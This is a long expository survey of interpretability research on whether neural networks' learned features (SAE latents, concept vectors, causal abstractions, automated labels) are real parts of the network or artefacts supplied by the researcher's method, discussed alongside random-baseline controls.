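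Leask and colleagues' method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing some information, and they call the latent novel. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had, and they call it a reconstruction latent. They use it to replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE instead of adding it alongside them.

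Testing every combination would have taken too long, so for GPT-2 they counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, or about 43 per cent, were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar latent. Adding all the novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's squared error by almost 10 per cent, which shows that the smaller SAE was incomplete.

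Some of the reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". This suggested that those reconstruction latents weren't atomic.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE to break such latents down. It works like an ordinary SAE but is trained on the directions in another SAE's dictionary instead of a network's activations. They applied it to the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four on average to rebuild each direction.

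A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", along with others for astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Hänni and colleagues warned that almost any direction is a sum of enough others, but this concern applies less here because each sum uses few meta-latents. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to identify the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

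However, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. In a forum post about these experiments, three of the researchers write that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents". They don't know whether the remainder is unique to Einstein or would break down further.

They also warn that meta-latents may not be more basic than the latents they make up. They point out that "Einstein" is narrower than "man", and it is also narrower than "scientist". Recognising scientists in general may well take more ability than recognising one famous scientist. If so, the decomposition does poorly on Cummins's requirement that the parts be less sophisticated than the whole.

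Bart and colleagues connect this to two philosophical models of how concepts are structured. On the containment model, a concept has other concepts as parts. On the inferential model, a disposition to infer one concept from the other links "Einstein" to "scientist". A sum of directions looks like containment, but inference could also produce it. If a model that processes "Einstein" nearly always processes "German" and "physicist" too, the most efficient "Einstein" latent is one that includes those directions itself. On the inferential model, the links between concepts can also be circular, with "Einstein" leading to "physicist" and "physicist" leading back to "Einstein", in which case there would be no bottom layer of concepts to find. Bart and colleagues don't commit to either model.

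They have some evidence that the parts can act separately. When they replaced GPT-2's "Tokyo" latent with its "Paris" latent, the model's top predictions about Tokyo all switched, to France, French, Europe and the euro. When they changed only some of the meta-latents, the predictions switched to French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia, though the result for Japan was fairly close. Other edits made less sense. Adding a meta-latent for words containing "us" could move Tokyo to France, and they found no satisfying explanation. They tried only a few pairs of cities.

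These experiments count against the idea that an SAE's latents are atoms, but they don't show that a network has no atoms. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest current case that smallest parts exist. They start from the same weighted sum of directions as Hänni and colleagues, but assume that a model has M atomic directions, that no strength is negative, and that at most K are positive for any input. They also assume that the directions are different enough for the activation to determine the strengths.

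From this they prove that the atoms are the only efficient dictionary if the inputs include every combination of K atoms at sufficiently varied strengths. No other dictionary can reproduce all the activations exactly with fewer than K active latents per input. A dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K active latents for some inputs.

The coloured shapes don't meet the theorem's condition, because red never occurs with blue and the strengths never vary. They are therefore not a counterexample, even though the combined latents need one active latent where the atoms need two. Suppose the network also represented how red a shape was, and a pale red triangle had the activation ½ red + triangle. The "red triangle" latent contains equal amounts of both, so it couldn't reconstruct this activation alone. Whether real activations can be reconstructed with fewer combined latents than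 atoms therefore depends partly on how much the strengths vary.

The theorem shows what would follow if atoms existed, but not that they do. To test the theory, Peng and colleagues derived predictions about SAEs too small to hold every atom. Such an SAE should find the atoms most common in its training data, and larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. They can prove only a fairly weak guarantee. If the frequency of the nth most common atom is proportional to 1/n², for example, the number of atoms an SAE is guaranteed to find grows only with the square root of its size. In simulations, SAEs found many more atoms than the guarantee.

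Researchers trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two embedding models, which turn each text into a single list of numbers. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. The overlap was at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the data vary most.

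The theory also predicts that general latents lost through splitting will return in larger SAEs. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every pet in the data is a dog or a cat. If an SAE has only one latent for them, the best choice is roughly "pet". With two, it does better to learn "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", so no latent responds to pets in general. With three, it can learn each atom separately, and the "pet" latent returns.

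Bart and colleagues found latents with a similar structure. In a larger SAE, a latent for the word "talk" split into seven. The ones they list shared a meta-latent for speaking, and most also had others, such as one for verbs used as nouns. They suspect this structure appeared largely because they had trained the meta-SAE on dictionaries of several sizes at once, which made latents resembling those in the smaller dictionaries more common in its training data.

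Peng and colleagues tested their prediction on words beginning with "a". For SAEs of three sizes, the table gives the share of words with each opening on which the best latent for "a" was active:

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent nearly disappeared and then came back, but it no longer disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents per text as the largest ones. They take this as a sign that splitting may come mainly from limiting the number of active latents too strictly.

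Peng and colleagues also wrote latents from small SAEs as sums of latents from their largest SAE, which they used as stand-ins for atoms. Leask and colleagues had done the reverse, and found that latents from a large SAE were sums of latents much like those in a small one. Neither result shows which latents are more basic, because each team chose which ones to treat as basic before it started. The directions that persist in SAEs with 4,096 or more latents are better evidence, since finding them doesn't require treating any one SAE's latents as basic. But Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the theory on the internal activations of models that generate text.

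If they are right, researchers would have a principled reason to prefer one dictionary to its rivals. That would answer the objection that the parts are arbitrary, but it wouldn't stop the regress. An atom in this theory is a direction that isn't a mixture of other atomic directions, and "dog" could be one. The largest dictionary for one of the models has latents for "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns / rosti". A "hash browns" direction might be atomic, but the concept it represents is hardly simple, and researchers would still have to explain how the model detects hash browns.

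### Agreement between training runs

SAEs of the same size trained on the same data can still differ, because training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and paired latents across them. They counted a latent as shared if the weights that read it from the activation and the direction it writes both matched those of the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

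Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained from nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good labels, so a single run can miss features that people would find meaningful. Training for longer increased the overlap, but making the dictionary larger reduced it, which counts against the expectation that larger SAEs will converge on a single true list of features.

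Agreement also depends on the type of SAE. SAEs with the sparsity penalty described earlier agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents for each input. This may help explain why Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94 per cent of latents when they compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Their dictionaries were also mostly smaller, and they compared only the directions that latents write.

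In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked which latents fail to reappear across runs and whether they matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though this figure isn't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose because the model and the matching rule were different. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or hardly any.

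The latents that rarely reappeared in other runs tended to respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing some stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Removing the stable latents still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. So the lack of agreement between runs is less serious than a simple count suggests, at least for this model.

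The unstable latents' individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space, so they weren't just noise either. In the same way, two people can draw axes at different angles on a sheet of paper and both describe the position of every point. If some of a network's activations are like this, the runs recover the same space and differ only in their axes. Evidence that one particular axis is a smallest part would then have to come from somewhere else, such as how later layers use it.

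Several proposals from 2026 try to make the results more consistent:

- Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, its reconstructions were nearly as good as a normal SAE's.
- *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) constrains the SAE's weights during training.
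- *Tree SAE* organises latents into a hierarchy, so that general and specific ones can exist side by side.
- *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) trains an SAE on a set of concepts chosen in advance, and its examples include new combinations of them in an image generator.

Choosing the concepts in advance avoids disagreement about the parts only because the researcher has already decided what they are. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the parts are correct either. All the runs have the same training objective, so they could all agree on the nine coloured shapes and miss the six features the network uses.

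### Whether one decomposition has to be right

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one correct decomposition. In their view, feature splitting seems like a failure only to someone who makes that assumption. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no level is more truly the mechanism than the others. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so the best one may depend on whether a researcher wants to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

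This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an explanation has to reach the smallest parts. The curve circuit explains how a network uses lines to detect curves, whether or not there is a unique way to break down "line". To avoid the regress, each step must lead to something simpler, and a step can do that even if other decompositions would also have worked.

This argument is weaker as a defence of feature splitting. Ion channels are parts of a neuron and produce its firing, but a "Siamese" latent isn't part of a "cat" latent and doesn't produce its activity. The two latents are narrower and broader descriptions of the same activations, not two levels of a mechanism. A pluralist can still say that both descriptions are useful. Someone who wants to stop a model from mentioning cats needs the broad latent, and someone studying how it tells breeds apart needs the narrow ones.

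Some decompositions contradict each other, however, and pluralism can't make both right, just as two maps at different scales can't both be right if they disagree about where the roads go. Suppose again that the training data for the coloured shapes contain no red triangles. The six separate latents can reconstruct a red triangle, but the eight combined latents can't. If the network's activation for a red triangle turns out to be red + triangle, the combined latents give a wrong account of how the network combines colour and shape, even if they were useful for every familiar example.

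Pluralists also concede the critics' point if a decomposition's only merit is its usefulness to a researcher. "Einstein consists of scientist, Germany and famous person" would then describe a convenient way of handling the model without explaining how the model represents Einstein, and other researchers could choose other parts without being wrong.

Williams and colleagues propose a stricter standard that includes causal understanding, so changing a part should have the effect that the decomposition leads people to expect. Giving Tokyo the French language and the euro without moving it out of Japan meets that standard reasonably well, but moving it to France with a meta-latent for "us" doesn't, because nobody would have predicted that effect from the label.

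## Whether the method supplies the concept

A decomposition can make accurate predictions even if its concepts came from the researcher. The finished list of features looks the same whether the researcher found "snout" in the network or supplied it. Researchers can introduce their own concepts through the list they search for, the shape they expect a concept to have, the map they use to match a network to an explanation, and the labels they give the parts. Much of the best evidence comes from controls, in which researchers replace the network or the concepts with something random and check whether the result gets worse.

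### Choosing the list

The most direct way to supply a concept is to give the method examples of it. Been Kim and colleagues did this in 2018 with concept activation vectors. To find the vector for "stripes", a researcher collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, records one layer's activations for both sets, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations from striped photographs.

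The researcher can then test how much a class such as "zebra" depends on stripes. For each zebra photograph x, the test calculates

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the photograph's activation and h turns an activation into the network's score for "zebra". S(x) is positive if a small step along the "stripes" direction would raise that score. If it is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, "stripes" scores 0.8. Kim and colleagues also retrained the vector against different random photographs, and threw out concepts whose scores looked like those of randomly chosen pictures.

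The test shows that the zebra score is sensitive to a direction associated with stripes. It doesn't explain how the network detects stripes, and it can't find a concept that nobody thought to supply example images of.

The choice of photographs matters more than one might expect. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, took one network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, using two collections of labelled photographs called ADE20k and Pascal. The simplest of their methods predicts the network's answer from the objects that people have marked in each picture. The concepts with the most weight were often quite different:

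| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The network was the same each time, so "dog" appeared in the explanation of "corn field" because of the photographs used. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal photographs and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried a method that labels single neurons, and 60 of the 123 neurons they compared got very different labels with the two datasets. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

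Concept activation vectors did no better. For 32 concepts, the vectors learned from the two collections had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so on average they were almost at right angles. Yet most of the vectors were fairly good at detecting their concepts. This could happen if each vector combines the network's real "rock" direction with cues that go with rocks in one set of photographs. If each vector adds nine such cues to the real direction, all at right angles and equally strong, and the two sets of cues don't overlap, the cosine is only 1/10. So the network could still have a "rock" direction, but neither vector is good evidence of what that direction is.

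Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" makes sense only if the network can recognise a bed without first recognising the bedroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore measured how easily a simple classifier could learn each concept from a trained network's activations. They used normalised average precision, which is higher the more reliably a classifier ranks pictures with the concept above pictures without it, after adjusting for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes they were used to explain. The gap was wider for bird species, with 2.3 per cent for the explanatory features and 65.9 per cent for the species.

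"Bathroom" scored 43.3. The five concepts that mattered most in explaining it were "toilet" (39.9), "shower" (18.8), "countertop" (12.6), "bathtub" (11.1) and "screen door" (9.6). By Cummins's measures this is a poor explanation, because recognizing each part seems to take more ability than recognizing the whole.

There are two replies. First, the comparison favours the scenes, because researchers trained a whole network to recognise them and only a linear classifier to recognise the concepts. Second, several weak detectors can combine into a strong one. If five independent detectors are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84 per cent of the time. But this second reply changes the explanation, because the network would then be combining several unreliable cues, and "bathtub" would be a misleading name for one of them.

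A longer list would leave out fewer concepts, but people find long lists hard to use. In an experiment with 125 participants, people recognised 72 per cent of the concepts present in a picture when they had 8 to look for, and 57 per cent when they had 32. With 8 concepts they predicted the network's answer 65 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 60 per cent they managed after seeing only examples of each class.

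Conceptor, which Hila Chefer and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes its list from the model instead. It works on text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt into a picture. Such a model stores each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, and Conceptor searches for a weighted mix of these,

w* = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + αₙwₙ

that makes the model produce pictures like those it produces for the target concept. The advantage is that the mix drives the model, so anyone can change a weight and see what happens to the picture. But the candidates are all words, so the parts come with human labels and with everything the model has already learned about them. If "dog" came out as a mix of "puppy" and "hound", the mix would explain nothing. Even a surprising mix shows only which other words can stand in for "dog", not how the model gets from the word to a picture of one.

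Supplying a list of concepts is easiest to defend when the list is used to test a hypothesis. A doctor who suspects that a network diagnoses skin cancer from the ruler in the photograph has to supply the concept "ruler" to find out, and the test could show that the suspicion is wrong. This defence doesn't extend to claims that the network's own concept is made up of the listed concepts.

### Choosing the shape

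An SAE doesn't require a list of concepts, but according to *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), it does need concepts to have a particular shape, which depends on the SAE's design.

In the standard design, a latent's strength is above zero only when w · x + c is above zero. The activations x that meet this condition all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can pick out dogs and nothing else only if a flat boundary can separate dogs from everything else.

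Suppose three groups of activations lie along a line, at −3, 1 and 3. A latent that is active above 2 picks out the group at 3. But no single threshold picks out the group at 1, because at least one of the other groups is always on the same side. The same is true in any number of dimensions when one group lies between two others.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial data in two dimensions, with some groups of points near the centre and others further out. They scored latents with F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. A latent that is active on every example, and on twice as many other points, gets 0.5. The standard SAE and a variant called JumpReLU, in which a latent stays off until it passes a learned threshold, both scored 1 on a group far from the centre. On a group close to the centre, neither ever scored above 0.5.

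TopK SAEs have a different weakness because they use the same number of latents for every input. This works badly if some concepts take up more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues made five groups that spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE could account for 80 per cent of the variance in a group only when it was allowed more latents than the group had dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE, SpaDE, whose latents respond to activations near a learned point. It scored 1 on both groups in the first experiment. But it also split one group in two, and its design requires concepts to be separated by distance. They don't claim that it suits every network.

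Some SpaDE latents perfectly picked out one of ten classes of photograph from the activations of DINOv2, an image network. One of these classes was the English springer, a breed of spaniel. It was the only dog breed among the ten, so a latent for dogs in general would have scored just as well. The SAE learned the latent without labels for dogs, but the choice of classes determined which concept the researchers could attribute to it.

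Real networks do seem to have concepts of different shapes. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that a method can recover a shape like this by finding either a few directions that span the plane containing the circle or points spread around the circle itself. Three evenly spaced directions could reconstruct every day without any of them representing a particular day, while seven points could give one part for each day. So whether the decomposition contains "Tuesday" can depend on which kind of part the researcher chose to look for.

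An SAE can fail to find the right concepts even when the activations have exactly the structure it is meant to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations with this structure by adding together about 20 directions at a time out of 3,200, in a space of 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE the right number of latents. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, and one found only 3, although they accounted for about two-thirds of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems likely in language, TopK found 43 per cent and the others between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

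SAEs learn their concepts from the network's activations. An SAE's design, such as its use of flat boundaries, limits which concepts it can find, but its dictionary of directions contains no information about dogs or anything else before training. Researchers make a mistake when they treat the concepts it finds as a complete list, or when the method cuts a circle into pieces and they assume the network uses the same pieces. They can guard against this by using several designs that require different shapes. A concept that appears in all of them is less likely to come from the shape that any one requires.

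### Choosing the map

Causal abstraction is a formal way to ask whether a network follows a particular procedure, such as "work out who gave the mango, then name the other person". A procedure is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a way to match the network's internal states to the procedure's steps so that changing a step has the same effect as changing the matching state.

The sentence "Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to" should end with "Juana". A simple procedure for completing it is to check whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then name the other person. To test whether a network uses this procedure, a researcher runs the network on this sentence and on another in which the first person mentioned is the giver. The researcher then copies the part of the activation that is supposed to hold the giver's position from the second run into the first.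 If the network uses the procedure, it should now answer "Kristi". The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

Before making the swap, the researcher has to find the right part of the activation. They use a map φ to rewrite the activation as a new list of numbers, some of which are meant to hold the giver's position. They then swap those numbers, apply the map in reverse, and let the network continue. The map is usually linear, which amounts to rotating the axes, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

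Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. Their theorem says that any procedure for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under some fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible answer. Roughly, a sufficiently complicated map could then do the following:

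1. Identify the input from its activation, since no other input produces the same one.
2. Work out the giver's position for that input and put it in the numbers set aside for it.
3. After the swap, work out what the procedure would now answer.
4. Return an activation that makes the rest of the network give that answer.

The score would be perfect, but the map would be following the procedure instead of the network.

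This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on Pythia models, the language models that Smith studied. The maps scored 100 per cent on the mango task even when the model had random weights. They could also match the procedure to two small models that fail the task after training. On a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, random networks reached over 80 per cent, but one procedure, which starts by copying the first input, stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps. The theorem is about maps that could exist, and researchers can't necessarily train all of them.

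Restricting the map to be linear makes the test partly informative again. With a linear map, the score on the largest Pythia model tested rose roughly as the model got better at the task, and came close to perfect only after full training. In the network for comparing pairs, some layers fitted the procedure much better than others with linear maps, but these differences disappeared with non-linear maps.

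The restriction to linear maps works only if the network stores the giver's position in a linear form. That is another assumption about shape, and a researcher who relaxes it to look for concepts of other shapes loses the restriction's protection. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and say they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even they can supply part of the answer.

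A better safeguard is to test the map on cases unlike those it was trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. A map that locates where the network stores the giver's position should still work on new names, but one that has in effect memorised which activation goes with which sentence can't.

This objection applies less to the swap of Texas for California in an attribution graph, because researchers had trained the features to reproduce the model's layers rather than to make the swap succeed.

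### Choosing the label

Labeling features brings human concepts back into methods that avoided them earlier. Language models now write most of the labels. In a typical procedure, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 passages that activated a latent most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to describe what the passages had in common. To score the description, they gave it to a separate copy of the model along with 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent, and asked which passages activated it. The score is the share of correct answers.

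Other scoring methods include "fuzzing" and "simulation". In fuzzing, researchers highlight words in each passage and ask a model which highlights mark the words that activate the latent. In simulation, which takes more compute, a model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

A description can score well without naming the right concept, because the 50 passages that don't activate the latent are chosen at random and the description only has to separate the latent's passages from ordinary text. If a latent responds to Arabic letters and the random passages are all in English, even the label "Arabic grammar" could score 100 per cent. Random sampling rarely picks the Persian or scrambled Arabic passages that would expose the mistake. Similarly, a label for dogs would need to be tested on passages about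 foxes.

Automatic labelling describes a latent after the SAE has learned it, so a bad label doesn't change what the latent responds to and can be replaced. But researchers also use high label scores as evidence that an SAE has found the network's own concepts. High scores support that claim only if scores are lower when the network has no learned concepts to find.

### Random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had the models' initial weights. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Another language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

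In the larger models, the labels for latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. The gap was wider in the smallest models. The SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as accurately as those of the trained networks.

The scores did fall in another control, in which Heap and colleagues kept the trained model but replaced each word's starting numbers with new random ones every time the word appeared. Labels for the resulting latents did little better than chance. This suggests that random networks do so well because they process each word consistently, even though they haven't learned what it means. The word "bridge" produces related activations wherever it appears, so an SAE can find a latent for it. The label "the word bridge" will be correct, but the concept came from the text and was only preserved by the network.

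Heap and colleagues then looked for a measurement that could tell the networks apart, and tried the entropy of the tokens that activate a latent. If a share pₜ of a latent's total activation falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that responds only to "bridge" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to "bridge", "tunnel", "road" and "ferry" has an entropy of 2.

| Network | Label score | Entropy |
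|---|---|---|
| Trained | high | rises in later layers |
| Random weights | similar in larger models | usually low |
| Trained, with random numbers for words | near chance | high |

Entropy can't replace the label score, because the model that received only noise also had high entropy. Only the trained networks had both good labels and latents that responded to more varied words in later layers. This is decent evidence that some of those latents reflect something learned in training, although a latent can respond to many words without representing an abstract concept.

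### Random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but made parts of the SAE random. They tried three restrictions on SAEs with 73,728 latents, using Google's Gemma 2 2B. One froze each latent's output direction at a random value. Another froze the input weights at random values, which largely determined in advance what would activate each latent. The mildest let the output directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The reconstruction and editing figures below come from two different SAE designs.

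| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions fixed | Reading weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Success at editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

In the editing test, a researcher copies some latent strengths from one city to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris. The test measures whether this can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

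The paper's main claim is that random baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the closest matches come mostly from the mildest restriction, which leaves the SAE plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to the starting point, so each latent can move a long way towards a real feature. SAEs with fully fixed parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

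The same caution applies to the labels. The mildly restricted SAE had an average label score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, but it was still free to learn what activates each latent, which is what the labels describe. Fixing the reading weights is a fairer test, and about 30 per cent of latents still had label scores above 0.7. A random direction through a trained network's activations can therefore have a readable label fairly often, though much less often than the headline result suggests.

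The sparse probing result is more damaging. In this test, researchers use labelled examples to choose the latent that best detects a concept, such as positive reviews, and then measure its accuracy. Guessing would score 0.5. An SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one, and fixing the reading weights lowered the score only to 0.65. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will probably track positive reviews fairly well, and the researcher supplies the concept by using labelled examples to find that latent.

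Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Their editing scores support that reading. Fixing the directions at random lowered the score by more than 0.1, which shouldn't have happened if learning them made no difference.

### Random concepts

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, applied the check to the scoring methods. They studied explanations of image classifiers that consist of a few concept directions, each with a number for its importance. To score such an explanation, researchers calculate an answer from the concepts and compare it with the network's answer. An explanation made of random concepts should score worse than a perfect one.

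For the last layer of a network, a perfect explanation is available, because the layer simply multiplies the activation by a set of weights for each class. Kumar and Ahuja used those weights as the concepts, with their sizes as the importances. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. The table shows how often the answer calculated from the explanation matched the network's top choice:

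| Scoring method | Perfect | Random importances | Random concepts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| From ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

ConceptSHAP and ICE are earlier methods for finding concepts, each with its own way of scoring them. Kumar and Ahuja propose SURF. The ConceptSHAP score gets the order backwards. It trains an extra network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activation from the concepts, and that network can apparently produce the right answers even from random concepts. Unrestricted maps in causal abstraction had the same problem. The ICE score doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect errors in them.

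SURF multiplies the strength of each concept by its importance and adds up the results. It trains nothing, so anything it gets right must come from the explanation. It also compares the probabilities of all the classes, because the top choice can be right by luck. With random importances, the top choice still matched 97.5 per cent of the time, but the error in the probabilities rose from 0 to 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible.

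The methods people use do badly by this stricter measure. With five concepts for each class, CRAFT's explanations matched the network's top choice 91 per cent of the time, but their error was 0.88, about the same as for random concepts. SAEs did best of the seven methods, with an error of 0.20. However, SURF works only on the last layer, where the network has already done most of the recognising. It can show whether "snout" and "fur" account for the answer "dog", but not how the network detected the snout.

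### Which controls tell finding from supplying

A control helps only if it removes the suspected source of the concept and leaves the others in place. Randomising the network's weights removes what the network learned but keeps the text, so it can show when a latent comes from the words alone. Replacing the concepts with random ones removes the explanation but keeps the scoring method, so it can show when the method produces the right answers by itself. Testing a map on new names can show when it has memorised its training sentences.

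Results from an SAE with random directions are harder to interpret, because the rest of the SAE still learns from a trained network. A good score may mean that the test is too easy, or that the SAE found the concept through the parts that were trained. Label scores and sparse probing scores are weak evidence on their own, since both can stay high when an important part of the analysis is random.

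A researcher who claims to have found a "dog" latent should be able to show that no similar latent appears when the network's weights are random, that the label still fits when the test includes foxes and wolves, and that changing the latent affects the network's answers about dogs more than changing a random direction does. The test on foxes may be the most useful, because it checks the distinction that the decomposition is supposed to explain.

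## How learned representations differ from human concepts

A "dog" latent could pass all these tests and still do less than a person's concept of a dog. It might separate dogs from foxes and affect the network's answers about dogs, but have no connection with barking, leads or puppies. Researchers would then have explained how the network sorts photographs, but it would be misleading to say they had explained the concept "dog".

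*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives two conditions that part of a model must meet to represent a concept. The part must be active when the input is an instance of the concept (coactivation). Removing or altering the part must also remove or change the concept's effect on the model's predictions (functional role). For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can't add without it.

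A part can meet one condition and not the other. In the earlier example of dogs on lawns, a unit for green texture would be active on most pictures of dogs, but removing it might not change the answer "dog". A unit that corrects for the brightness of every picture may be essential for recognising dogs even though it is no more active on dogs than on cars.

Freiesleben applies these conditions to the claim that single units represent human concepts. Much of the evidence for the claim comes from network dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. People outline objects, parts and textures in a large set of pictures. Researchers then find the areas where a unit is most active and compare them with the outlined areas:

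overlap score = area in both ÷ area in either

Even the best examples scored no more than 0.30, and Bau and colleagues counted a unit as representing a concept if it scored as little as 0.04. In ResNet, the network with the best results, few units reached 0.04 for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts had a matching unit. Some of those concepts had many matching units, with up to 37 for "airplane".

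These scores are better than they look. Two areas of equal size score 0.30 if they share 46 per cent of their area. If a unit is active over 0.5 per cent of the total area of the pictures and an unrelated concept covers 1 per cent, they would score about 0.003 by chance. A score of 0.04 is more than ten times that, but it is still a weak match, because two areas of equal size with that score share less than 8 per cent of their area.

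The functional role is harder to find. When Zhou and colleagues removed units in 2018, the network's overall performance hardly changed, but performance on particular classes fell by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 "airplane" units would probably do little harm, but this doesn't follow. If many units carry much the same information, the network can rely on the rest when a few are removed, and removing all of them could do far more damage than Zhou and colleagues measured.

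Freiesleben's evidence counts against labelling single units, but much less against labelling directions that researchers have tested by swapping features. Superposition leads one to expect that a network will spread a concept across many units, and Freiesleben's definition allows the "part" to be any combination of them. He cites experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos discouraged units from responding selectively to particular classes during training. This could improve the network's performance, so networks evidently don't need a separate unit for each concept. Directions can better meet the functional condition. For example, swapping Texas features for California ones changed the capital that Claude 3.5 Haiku named.

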